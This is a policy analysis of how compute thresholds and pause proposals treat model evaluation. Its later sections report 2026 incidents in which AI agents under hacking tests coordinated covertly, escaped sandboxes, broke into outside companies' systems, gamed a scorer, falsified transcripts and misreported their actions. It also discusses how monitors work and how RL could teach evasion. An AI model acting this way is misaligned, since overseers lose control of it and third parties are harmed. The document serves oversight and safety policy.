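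A developer can't measure its compute precisely enough to make these differences reliable. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which for an estimate of 9.8 × 10²⁴ means a range from about 6.9 × 10²⁴ to 12.7 × 10²⁴. The evaluation compute is about a tenth of the permitted error in either direction. Companies report the figure to two significant digits, so a total that included evaluation would appear on the form as 1.0 × 10²⁵, the same as the threshold.

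Erben and colleagues would allow an even rougher count. They found that the two standard ways of estimating compute, from the hardware used and from the model's size and training data, differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so they recommend requiring both estimates and taking the geometric mean. They would also let developers leave activities out of detailed tracking if together these make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. In the example, RL and evaluation together make up 11%, so the developer might not have to itemise either.

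This is tolerable in a law that uses compute to decide which models deserve closer attention. Erben and colleagues point out that such thresholds work in factors of ten, so an error of 20% rarely matters. In a pause, the threshold might be the point at which further training becomes illegal, and companies would have a strong reason to train as close to it as possible. Many models might then be in the same position as this one.

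SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, so the developer in the example could do ten times as much training and testing before the same problem arose, with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and another 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of tests.

### Whether evaluation should count

The best reason to count evaluation is that the regulator would no longer have to decide which rollouts were tests. A developer that wanted to stay below a cap could label its rollouts as evaluation, store them and train on a selection later. The Commission's rule would count those rollouts, but only if the developer admitted training on them or an inspector discovered it. A rule that counted every operation on a training cluster would include them regardless of how the developer labeled them.

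Such a rule would also be easier to check. Erben and colleagues explain that an estimate based on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran captures all the computation but doesn't separate it by purpose. An inspector could use this estimate as an upper limit, but would need the company's own logs to subtract the evaluations.

Evaluation sometimes improves a model, as when a developer tests many merged checkpoints and keeps the best. The Commission's exemption for purely diagnostic work probably does not cover this case, but the guidelines do not discuss it.

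Compute is useful to regulators only as a rough measure of capability, and testing a fixed model does not make it more capable. If evaluation compute counted toward a model's total, two identical models could have different legal status because one developer had tested its model more. The total would also keep rising after release as testing continued. The regulator would have to decide whether to include tests by government institutes, academics and customers, and someone would have to keep track of the compute those tests used.

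Counting evaluation compute could also discourage testing. The developer in the example could bring its total back under 10²⁵ FLOP by cutting its evaluations from 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to less than 0.2 × 10²⁴. It would then avoid a set of legal duties by learning less about its model, which is contrary to the law's purpose. Under a hard cap the incentive would be stronger, because every operation used for testing would leave one fewer for training.

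How much this matters depends on the kind of test. The evaluation described earlier, with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, used about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a model of this size, or less than 0.003% of the threshold, so nobody would skip it to save compute. Long agent tests use much more. A set of 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would use about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. Repeating it on 30 checkpoints would use the whole 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers trying to save compute would therefore mainly cut long tests repeated throughout training, which are the most likely to reveal that a model has become dangerous.

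California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Counting evaluation compute would help outsiders, who could compare the total with the capacity of the data centre. But developers would find it harder to predict whether the law applies, because nobody knows at the start of a training run how much testing the model will need, and a disturbing result halfway through might require ten times as much as planned.

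For a law like the AI Act, leaving evaluation out is better. The compute involved is usually smaller than the error in the estimate, and counting it would penalize testing. Mislabelled rollouts are a greater risk under a pause, but a pause could address them without counting tests toward the training cap. Developers could report evaluation compute as a separate total with its own generous allowance, and record where the transcripts went. If a developer trained on any of them, the entire evaluation would count toward the training total under the Commission's rule about discarded samples. In the example, the developer could use its 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for tests without penalty, but would exceed a cap of 10²⁵ if it trained on even the best few transcripts.

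## Late 2025: draft treaties that limit training, post-training and research

California, New York and the EU attach duties to large training runs. Several draft treaties would forbid such runs, and some would also limit post-training and research.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team. It has fifteen articles with commentary. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. That could take decades, so the agreement has no end date.

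The United States and China would lead the coalition of states, and each could veto its decisions. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor training runs, test models and update the definitions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still gives the same numbers for the limits on training.

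### Training, pre-training and post-training

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", using gradient-based methods or "other search/learning methods". It lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. Running a benchmark on fixed weights is not training under this definition, because it doesn't optimize the parameters. But the word "search" extends the definition beyond what most engineers would call training. Suppose a developer averages its saved checkpoints in many combinations, tests each mixture and keeps the best. This is a search for better weights, so the whole process, including the tests, is arguably a training run.

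The draft defines pre-training and post-training in much the usual way, but it also counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training, even if the method is the same as in pre-training. That training is therefore subject to the post-training limit, which is lower than the one for pre-training.

| Computation in one run | New pre-training | Post-training, including all training of older models |
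|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A developer might be halfway through a 10²⁶ FLOP pre-training run when the agreement takes effect. The unfinished model already exists and can answer questions, so it is probably an AI "created before" the agreement. Any further training would then count as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP. Finishing the run would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 500 times the limit. Without the special rule, the developer could have called the next stage a new pre-training run and claimed a limit ten times as high.

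Reinforcement learning (RL) would reach the limits quickly. The RL step in the first section's worked example used 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, mostly to generate rollouts. The draft has no detailed rules on what to count, but the words "computational process" suggest that rollouts count when they are part of RL. On that reading, a developer would have to report a run of about 30 such steps, and a run of about 300 steps would be illegal.

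Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also prevent developers from lowering their totals by using less precise arithmetic. Developers would have to count the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers would make training cheaper but would not reduce the official count.

A larger gap concerns repeated training. The EU's threshold is cumulative, but the MIRI draft's limits apply to each run separately. Read literally, the draft would let a developer improve an old model through a little over a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which together would exceed 10²⁴, without reporting any of them. Inspectors would surely call this evasion. The technical body can propose changes to the definitions, so it could close the gap by counting all training of the same model after a certain date.

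### The reasons for the limits

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settled on limiting compute because developers can estimate it before training and inspectors can check it.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the thresholds were chosen. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so MIRI chose one well below the largest runs of 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were close to the frontier at the time, had used four and five times as much computation, respectively. MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 threatened extinction, but it left a margin for algorithmic progress because it expected an agreement to be one or two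 years away from taking effect.

The ban would affect non-profit laboratories as well as the leading companies. The Allen Institute, for example, could not legally repeat the pre-training run for its 32-billion-parameter Olmo, because that run used about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6-FLOP estimate.

The reporting limit of 10²² FLOP is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach it. The draft requires states to put any larger cluster in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider it impractical to run the same sixteen chips for the two years needed to reach the limit on new models, 10²⁴ FLOP, but reaching the post-training limit of 10²³ would take only about ten weeks. A small group outside the monitoring system could therefore break the post-training rule much more easily than the rule on new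 models.

That lower limit exists because some models' weights are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

### Approval, checkpoints and the power to halt a run

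Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report its training code, its training data and the total computation it expects to use. Inspectors from the United States and China then check the code at the training facility. Both countries must approve the run in writing, so either can block a run in the other. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, so that nobody can benefit from algorithms invented in secret after the agreement. The technical body can approve a set of small changes in advance, so the developer doesn't need new permission for each one.

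*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, appeared online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was less strict because it treated 30 days without a response from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time, and did not require inspectors from both powers to sign.

The technical body can demand checkpoints of the model during a training run, as well as the final version. It can test these models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. If monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can halt that run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. It can also use test results to argue for tighter limits. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP proved unexpectedly good at designing viruses, the head of the agency could lower the limits immediately for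 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

This resembles the version of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett preferred, in which a single auditor tests every developer's models. Like them, Scher and colleagues do not specify what result should stop a training run or what evidence would let it resume. After a run is stopped, the developer could keep prompting the model to find out what went wrong, because this leaves the weights unchanged. To fix the problem with more training, it would probably need permission to restart the run.

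### Controlled, prohibited and unrestricted research

To slow algorithmic progress, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation needed. They also cover methods for spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, methods designed to evade the limits, and better AI chips or ways of making them.

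A division of the technical body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Scientists could continue controlled research if they let their governments monitor it and made it available for international review. No one could do prohibited research, and governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it.

Everything else would remain legal. The draft encourages work on applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. AI safety research is not on this list. A study of how a model represents a lie would still be unrestricted unless it also led to a much better way of training models.

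The book's version was broader. It restricted any improvement in "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", however small, and research into any kind of AI other than machine learning. A slightly cheaper way to run a chatbot could have been restricted. The November text covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. This restricts far less ordinary computer science, but officials would have to predict how much an idea will matter before anyone has tried it at full scale.

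### What evaluators could do

Two articles mention evaluation. One gives the technical body the power to test models, and the other lets it exempt activities such as "safety evaluations" from the training limits. Neither sets conditions for containing a model during a test. Most of the rules for evaluators therefore follow from the definition of training.

The draft allows a company to test an existing frontier model by prompting it, because this changes no weights and the draft treats it like any other inference. The company may run any number of tests at any scale without reporting them. If it uses a large cluster, however, inspectors will monitor the chips and can order a shutdown if they cannot rule out prohibited work.

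The company could also use most of what it learns from testing. It could build better scaffolding and use it in its products, because the research article restricts improvements in "methods for training". Scher and colleagues seem to want a wider rule. They write in their commentary that the prohibition should cover advances in inference algorithms, and that the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much more capable. But the definitions exclude prompting from the "methods used to create frontier models", a term the November version no longer uses in its research article. Officials could add inference methods to the restricted list later, but when the agreement took effect, a company could reasonably argue that these methods were legal.

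The company could also save its transcripts and train on them. It could fine-tune a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 830,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each while staying below 10²² FLOP, and it would not have to report this. The European Commission's rules would also count the computation that generated the transcripts, but the MIRI draft has no such provision.

If the company instead fine-tunes the model to reveal dangerous abilities, this counts as post-training because it changes the weights. A small amount is free of oversight, even if the purpose is to make the model better at designing weapons, but larger tests need approval. For a model like Reflection AI's Beam, a test on the scale Anthropic had in mind in 2023, up to 1% of the original training compute, would require a report, approved techniques and two inspectors. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 10²⁴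 FLOP, ten times the post-training limit.

A test that large would need an exception, which the head of the technical body could grant and either the United States or China could veto. Without one, the test could be treated as unauthorised development above the limits, which under the draft "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Other states could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort a military strike on the data centre. Even when a test is authorised, the draft does not require the evaluator to delete the more dangerous model afterwards. A good rule for exceptions would add that requirement, or at least have the technical body keep the weights.

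The hardest case is publishing an evaluation method that also improves training. A university group might write a program that reliably grades week-long programming projects. Evaluators need such a program to measure what agents can do, but a company could also use it to score RL attempts, and might get a much better model. The draft restricts research according to its likely effect, as the 2014 virus rule did, so the group's good intentions would not protect it. The group may publish if the improvement would be small. If it would be significant, officials would have to decide whether the work is controlled or prohibited, and publishing prohibited work would be illegal.

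The group could ask the technical body for a ruling before publishing. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that researchers in high-risk fields submit their plans and results for review, perhaps to an automated system. The paper also lists high-quality RL environments among the data that developers should keep secret. Because a test environment can be turned into an RL environment with little work, this secrecy requirement could make it hard to publish any demanding benchmark with its tasks and scoring programs. A workable compromise would be to publish the scores and a description of the method, and give the scoring programs only to approved evaluators.

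### Compute caps, audits and a limit at GPT-4

Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft treaty has the same main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but would forbid much more. Each state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit. The draft makes no exception for existing models. Read literally, it would bar a company from prompting its frontier model to test it, or even from keeping the weights. Under the treaty, an international agency would study powerful systems, and it might be the only body able to test them.

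Miotti and Wasil define compute to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. Their limit depends on the compute "required to develop" a system, so tests during development might count toward it. They do not propose to ban research into better algorithms and prompting techniques, but they expect such advances to make the limit less effective and plan to review it at least once a year. Under their proposal, the university group could publish its grading program, and governments might then lower the limit for everyone.

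In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, proposed a treaty that makes evaluation the basis for a pause. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. This approach avoids stopping work that turns out to be safe. But the institutes would need tests good enough to recognise an unacceptable risk, and in 2026 Anthropic still found that its own tests could not settle such questions. The institutes would also need the right to keep testing a model after pausing it.

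The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes stopping the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. The proposal covers a model if it has more than 10¹² parameters, if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if people expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. The open letter of 2023 set no numerical limits on size or training compute. The capability test, which requires only an expectation, has since become by far the strictest of the three. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about a tenth of the permitted parameters and used half the permitted computation, but its developer would have expected it to outperform GPT-4, which dates from early 2023.

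PauseAI would require independent testing before deployment, though it warns against relying on evaluations alone. If fine-tuning counts as training under its proposal, an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities could not fine-tune a frontier model until someone had guaranteed that the model was safe, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. PauseAI also suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of better training algorithms and of "runtime improvements", meaning better ways to run existing models. This covers inference more clearly than the MIRI draft does, but it restricts only publication, so a company could still develop such improvements and keep them secret.

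| Draft | Prompting an existing frontier model | Fine-tuning it to reveal dangerous abilities | Publishing an evaluation method that improves training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed | Free up to 10²² FLOP; approval up to 10²³; exception needed above that | Allowed if the improvement is small; otherwise officials decide |
| Miotti and Wasil | Forbidden for models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden for models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed |
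| PauseAI | Allowed | Probably forbidden without a guarantee of safety | Allowed at first; limits possible later |

### Objections to the research controls and the limits

The MIRI draft would make it illegal to teach or publish some ideas, which raises free speech problems. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear weapons, under which information about bomb design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. That precedent is uncertain, because when the US government tried in 1979 to stop a publication from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional.

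Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical. Progress can also come in jumps that leave no time to adjust the limits, and a different kind of AI might not need large clusters. They hope to keep the rules narrow enough to have little effect outside AI, but expect them to be fairly broad within it.

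There is good evidence that limits on training would not be enough on their own. According to Scher, about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more than about 10²¹ FLOP to develop, a tenth of the draft's reporting threshold. Because this research needs so little compute, controls on it are hard to enforce without watching people closely. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, software that monitors researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft would be easier to defend if it included an independent appeal against decisions to prohibit research, because the body that writes the categories also interprets them.

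Another objection is that a long halt would deprive safety researchers of stronger AI systems that could help them. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked on automating research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be capable enough to solve the hard problems, or might not be trustworthy, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble.

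One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so policymakers may dismiss it as extreme. The reply was that MIRI had concentrated on safety, while political feasibility had probably shaped the existing laws. The comparison is also a little unfair to MIRI, since those laws' thresholds mark where extra duties begin. The draft's equivalent is its reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, which is lower still.

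Another reader worried that the limits might be too high. If someone could build a superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes about 27 hours on a single H100, no government could enforce a low enough limit, and the reader argued that a plan should not depend on enforcing one. MIRI accepts that it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins, and that 10²² is too little even with methods that people develop illegally afterwards. MIRI later found that developers may catch up with existing models much faster than it had assumed, which makes both bets riskier.

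Whether the draft's controls are enough also depends on how capable existing models are when it takes effect. Scher and colleagues wrote it when running a model (inference) did not obviously do much to advance AI research, and warned that controls on inference would become necessary if that changed. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement began. Scher therefore proposes screening models' inputs and outputs for restricted research, and perhaps allowing chips to run only approved models.

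That would remove much of the freedom the draft gives to evaluators. To test whether a model can do AI research, an evaluator asks it to invent a better training method. If the model succeeds, the test provides a valuable warning but also produces prohibited research. An agreement would need to let approved evaluators run such tests and require them to report the result without keeping or sharing the method.

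## Summer 2026: harm during evaluations and OpenAI's partial pause

Most of the proposals described so far would let developers keep testing a model after they stop training it, because they assume that a test does little harm by itself. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training and some of its evaluations, which shows what one developer chose to stop and what it chose to continue when it had dangerous models running.

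### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it explained that it had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

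OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched for help with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and announced the connection the next day.

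Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

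The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible as written, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain.

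The models also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read. If a pause relied on transcripts to show what happened in a test, the developer would have to keep a copy that the model could not alter.

### Why the test was riskier than ordinary use

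The same weights would probably have done less damage in a product. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software that surround its public models. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, and OpenAI had given some of them far more reasoning tokens than its products allow. Evaluators ordinarily use large token budgets and leave out safeguards to elicit a model's capabilities, but this also makes the test more dangerous.

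OpenAI supervised these evaluations less closely than it supervised training. Before the incident, it had automated monitors on many of its frontier RL runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Staff had an earlier chance to stop the tests. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July. It restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and said it had shut down the research model's family and locked its weights by 23 July. It stopped all training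 and inference of the model itself on 25 July.

If a pause had banned only changes to the weights from 1 July, the break-in could still have happened, because the ExploitGym evaluation did not change the weights. A ban that began in April might have prevented it, because the agents' behaviour developed during RL. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some attempts to use improvised channels or tamper with the surrounding computers, which made such behaviour more likely later. Some of the training agents also used credentials they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face, so RL rollouts had reached outside systems weeks before the evaluation did.

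The laws described earlier fit this case badly. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, so it would not meet SB 53's condition for a loss of control. The EU's exclusion for testing does not cover real-world conditions, which OpenAI's agents reached without the company intending it. A rule that required developers to contain their agents and held them responsible when containment failed would apply from the start.

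### Incidents at outside testers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its hacking evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. All six took place in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had internet access, although Anthropic had written in the prompt that they did not.

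The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 extracted credentials, reached several hundred rows of a company's data, and continued the attack after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that a public site must be part of the simulation and published malicious software there, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

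The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached had noticed anything. This is a reason to require developers to review evaluation transcripts promptly, even when a test appears to have gone normally.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar incident disclosed by Meta, in which a model the company was developing hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up the environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

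Some pause proposals would rely on independent or government evaluators to test models. That makes the results more trustworthy, but these incidents show that it does not make the tests safe, so evaluators need the same security as developers.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions that a pause could attach to permission to test. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

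- run hacking tests in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and check this before each evaluation;
- confirm that the task can be solved;
- tell the model which systems and actions are off limits;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Evaluators should also ask the model to try to escape the sandbox before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A pause that banned all use of a dangerous model would prevent this check, which may provide the best evidence that later tests are safe.

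### What OpenAI stopped, and in what order

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

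This first stop covered inference, but it must also have interrupted a lot of training, because RL on programming tasks requires rollouts that run code.

OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The statement does not give the dates. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

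A separate set of restrictions applied to Astra, then an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. Much of the evidence came from recent evaluations, so OpenAI might not have learned this until later if it had stopped every evaluation after the break-in. It now required the strictest security for all work on Astra. On 18 August, some training and evaluations met that standard, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

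| Work | Does it change weights? | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | No | Blocked from 20 July |
| Research inference that could run code or reach the internet | Only when part of RL | Stopped, then resumed case by case |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Yes | Stopped for two weeks |
| Largest planned RL run | Yes | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Smaller training runs | Yes | Continued |
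| Astra training and evaluations on sufficiently secure systems | Training does | Continued |
| Other Astra training and evaluations | Training does | Stopped until OpenAI could secure them |

OpenAI decided what to pause mostly based on what a model could do while it was running. It stopped some evaluations, even though they didn't change any weights, and continued some training. Its statement doesn't mention pausing pre-training, during which a model has no tools to misuse.

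The two-week stop also depended on whether OpenAI intended to deploy a model, and the hold on the largest run concerned what that model might become as much as what it could already do. Astra workloads resumed in an order based partly on their purpose, but safety research had to meet the same security standard as everything else. Favouring safety work in this way is stricter than exempting it and gives developers less reason to mislabel other projects as safety research.

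A pause meant to limit capabilities could not rely on this line alone. A company could pre-train a model ten times larger than any before it on a sealed cluster with no tools, and the running model might pose little immediate danger. OpenAI's approach would allow this, but most supporters of a pause would want the company to stop. A limit on training compute, however, would not have contained the ExploitGym agents. A pause therefore needs both a training limit to restrain future models and a containment rule for existing ones.

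### One monitoring rule for training and evaluation

OpenAI's new monitoring requirement applies to all RL and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI extended the requirement for Astra to all inference with tools, including internal use. Like Anthropic's 2023 logging rule, the requirement applies to both training and testing rollouts, but it also requires someone to intervene.

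The monitoring system's detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

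OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. In the first section's worked example, an evaluation run and an RL step each used about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate text. Monitoring would add about 0.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to each, which is 20% of the evaluation's total. The RL step also has to update the weights, so monitoring would add about 15% to its total if the update uses a tenth of the attempts, as that example assumed, and about 5% if it uses all of them.

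The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total compute it monitors, so the figure does not mean that the company spends a fifth of all its computation on monitoring. The computation required looks manageable for a pause, although a small outside evaluator might need help to provide it.

Anthropic found one reason to treat training and evaluation slightly differently. It built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to modify the classifier for RL, because a model in training may learn to avoid whatever interrupts its tasks. The model could do this by staying inside the sandbox or by escaping undetected. A model with fixed weights cannot learn this from one test to the next. The same rule can cover both activities,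 but developers need to design the monitoring so that RL does not teach a model to evade it.

### The second pause and the shelved release

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a search task. OpenAI had limited the environment to stored copies of web pages. An automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet*. This was much slower than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set a month earlier for the most serious alerts, though this alert may not have been in that class.

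This time the pause was wider. The company's report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), announced a stop to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" describes only inference, all training and evaluation of those models stopped, including pre-training and multiple-choice tests. If it describes all three, OpenAI could continue any training or testing that involved no tools. The second reading fits the reason for the pause better, since the problem was an agent's access to the network. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported only that the company had paused training. If a treaty had the same ambiguity, one country could keep pre-training its next model while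 another believed the treaty prohibited this.

OpenAI would lift the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. If red-teaming means asking the most capable models to attack the sandbox, it is inference with tools, so the pause would need an exception for it. People or weaker models could do some of the work, but their failure to escape would not show that the strongest model would fail too.

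OpenAI had meanwhile planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. In some tests it did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

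The evaluations kept a model from the public, as intended, but the decision applied to deployment and did not by itself stop other work. OpenAI could still run more RL on the same weights and test the result, once its separate pause on training allowed it. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Most of the summer's incidents happened inside laboratories or at their testing partners, where a rule about deployment as California defines it would have had no effect.

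### Whether August was a real pause

There is a good case that OpenAI did pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Its framework had committed it to pausing when a model reached the critical level. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work and accepted delays to its research, without waiting for its competitors. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime.

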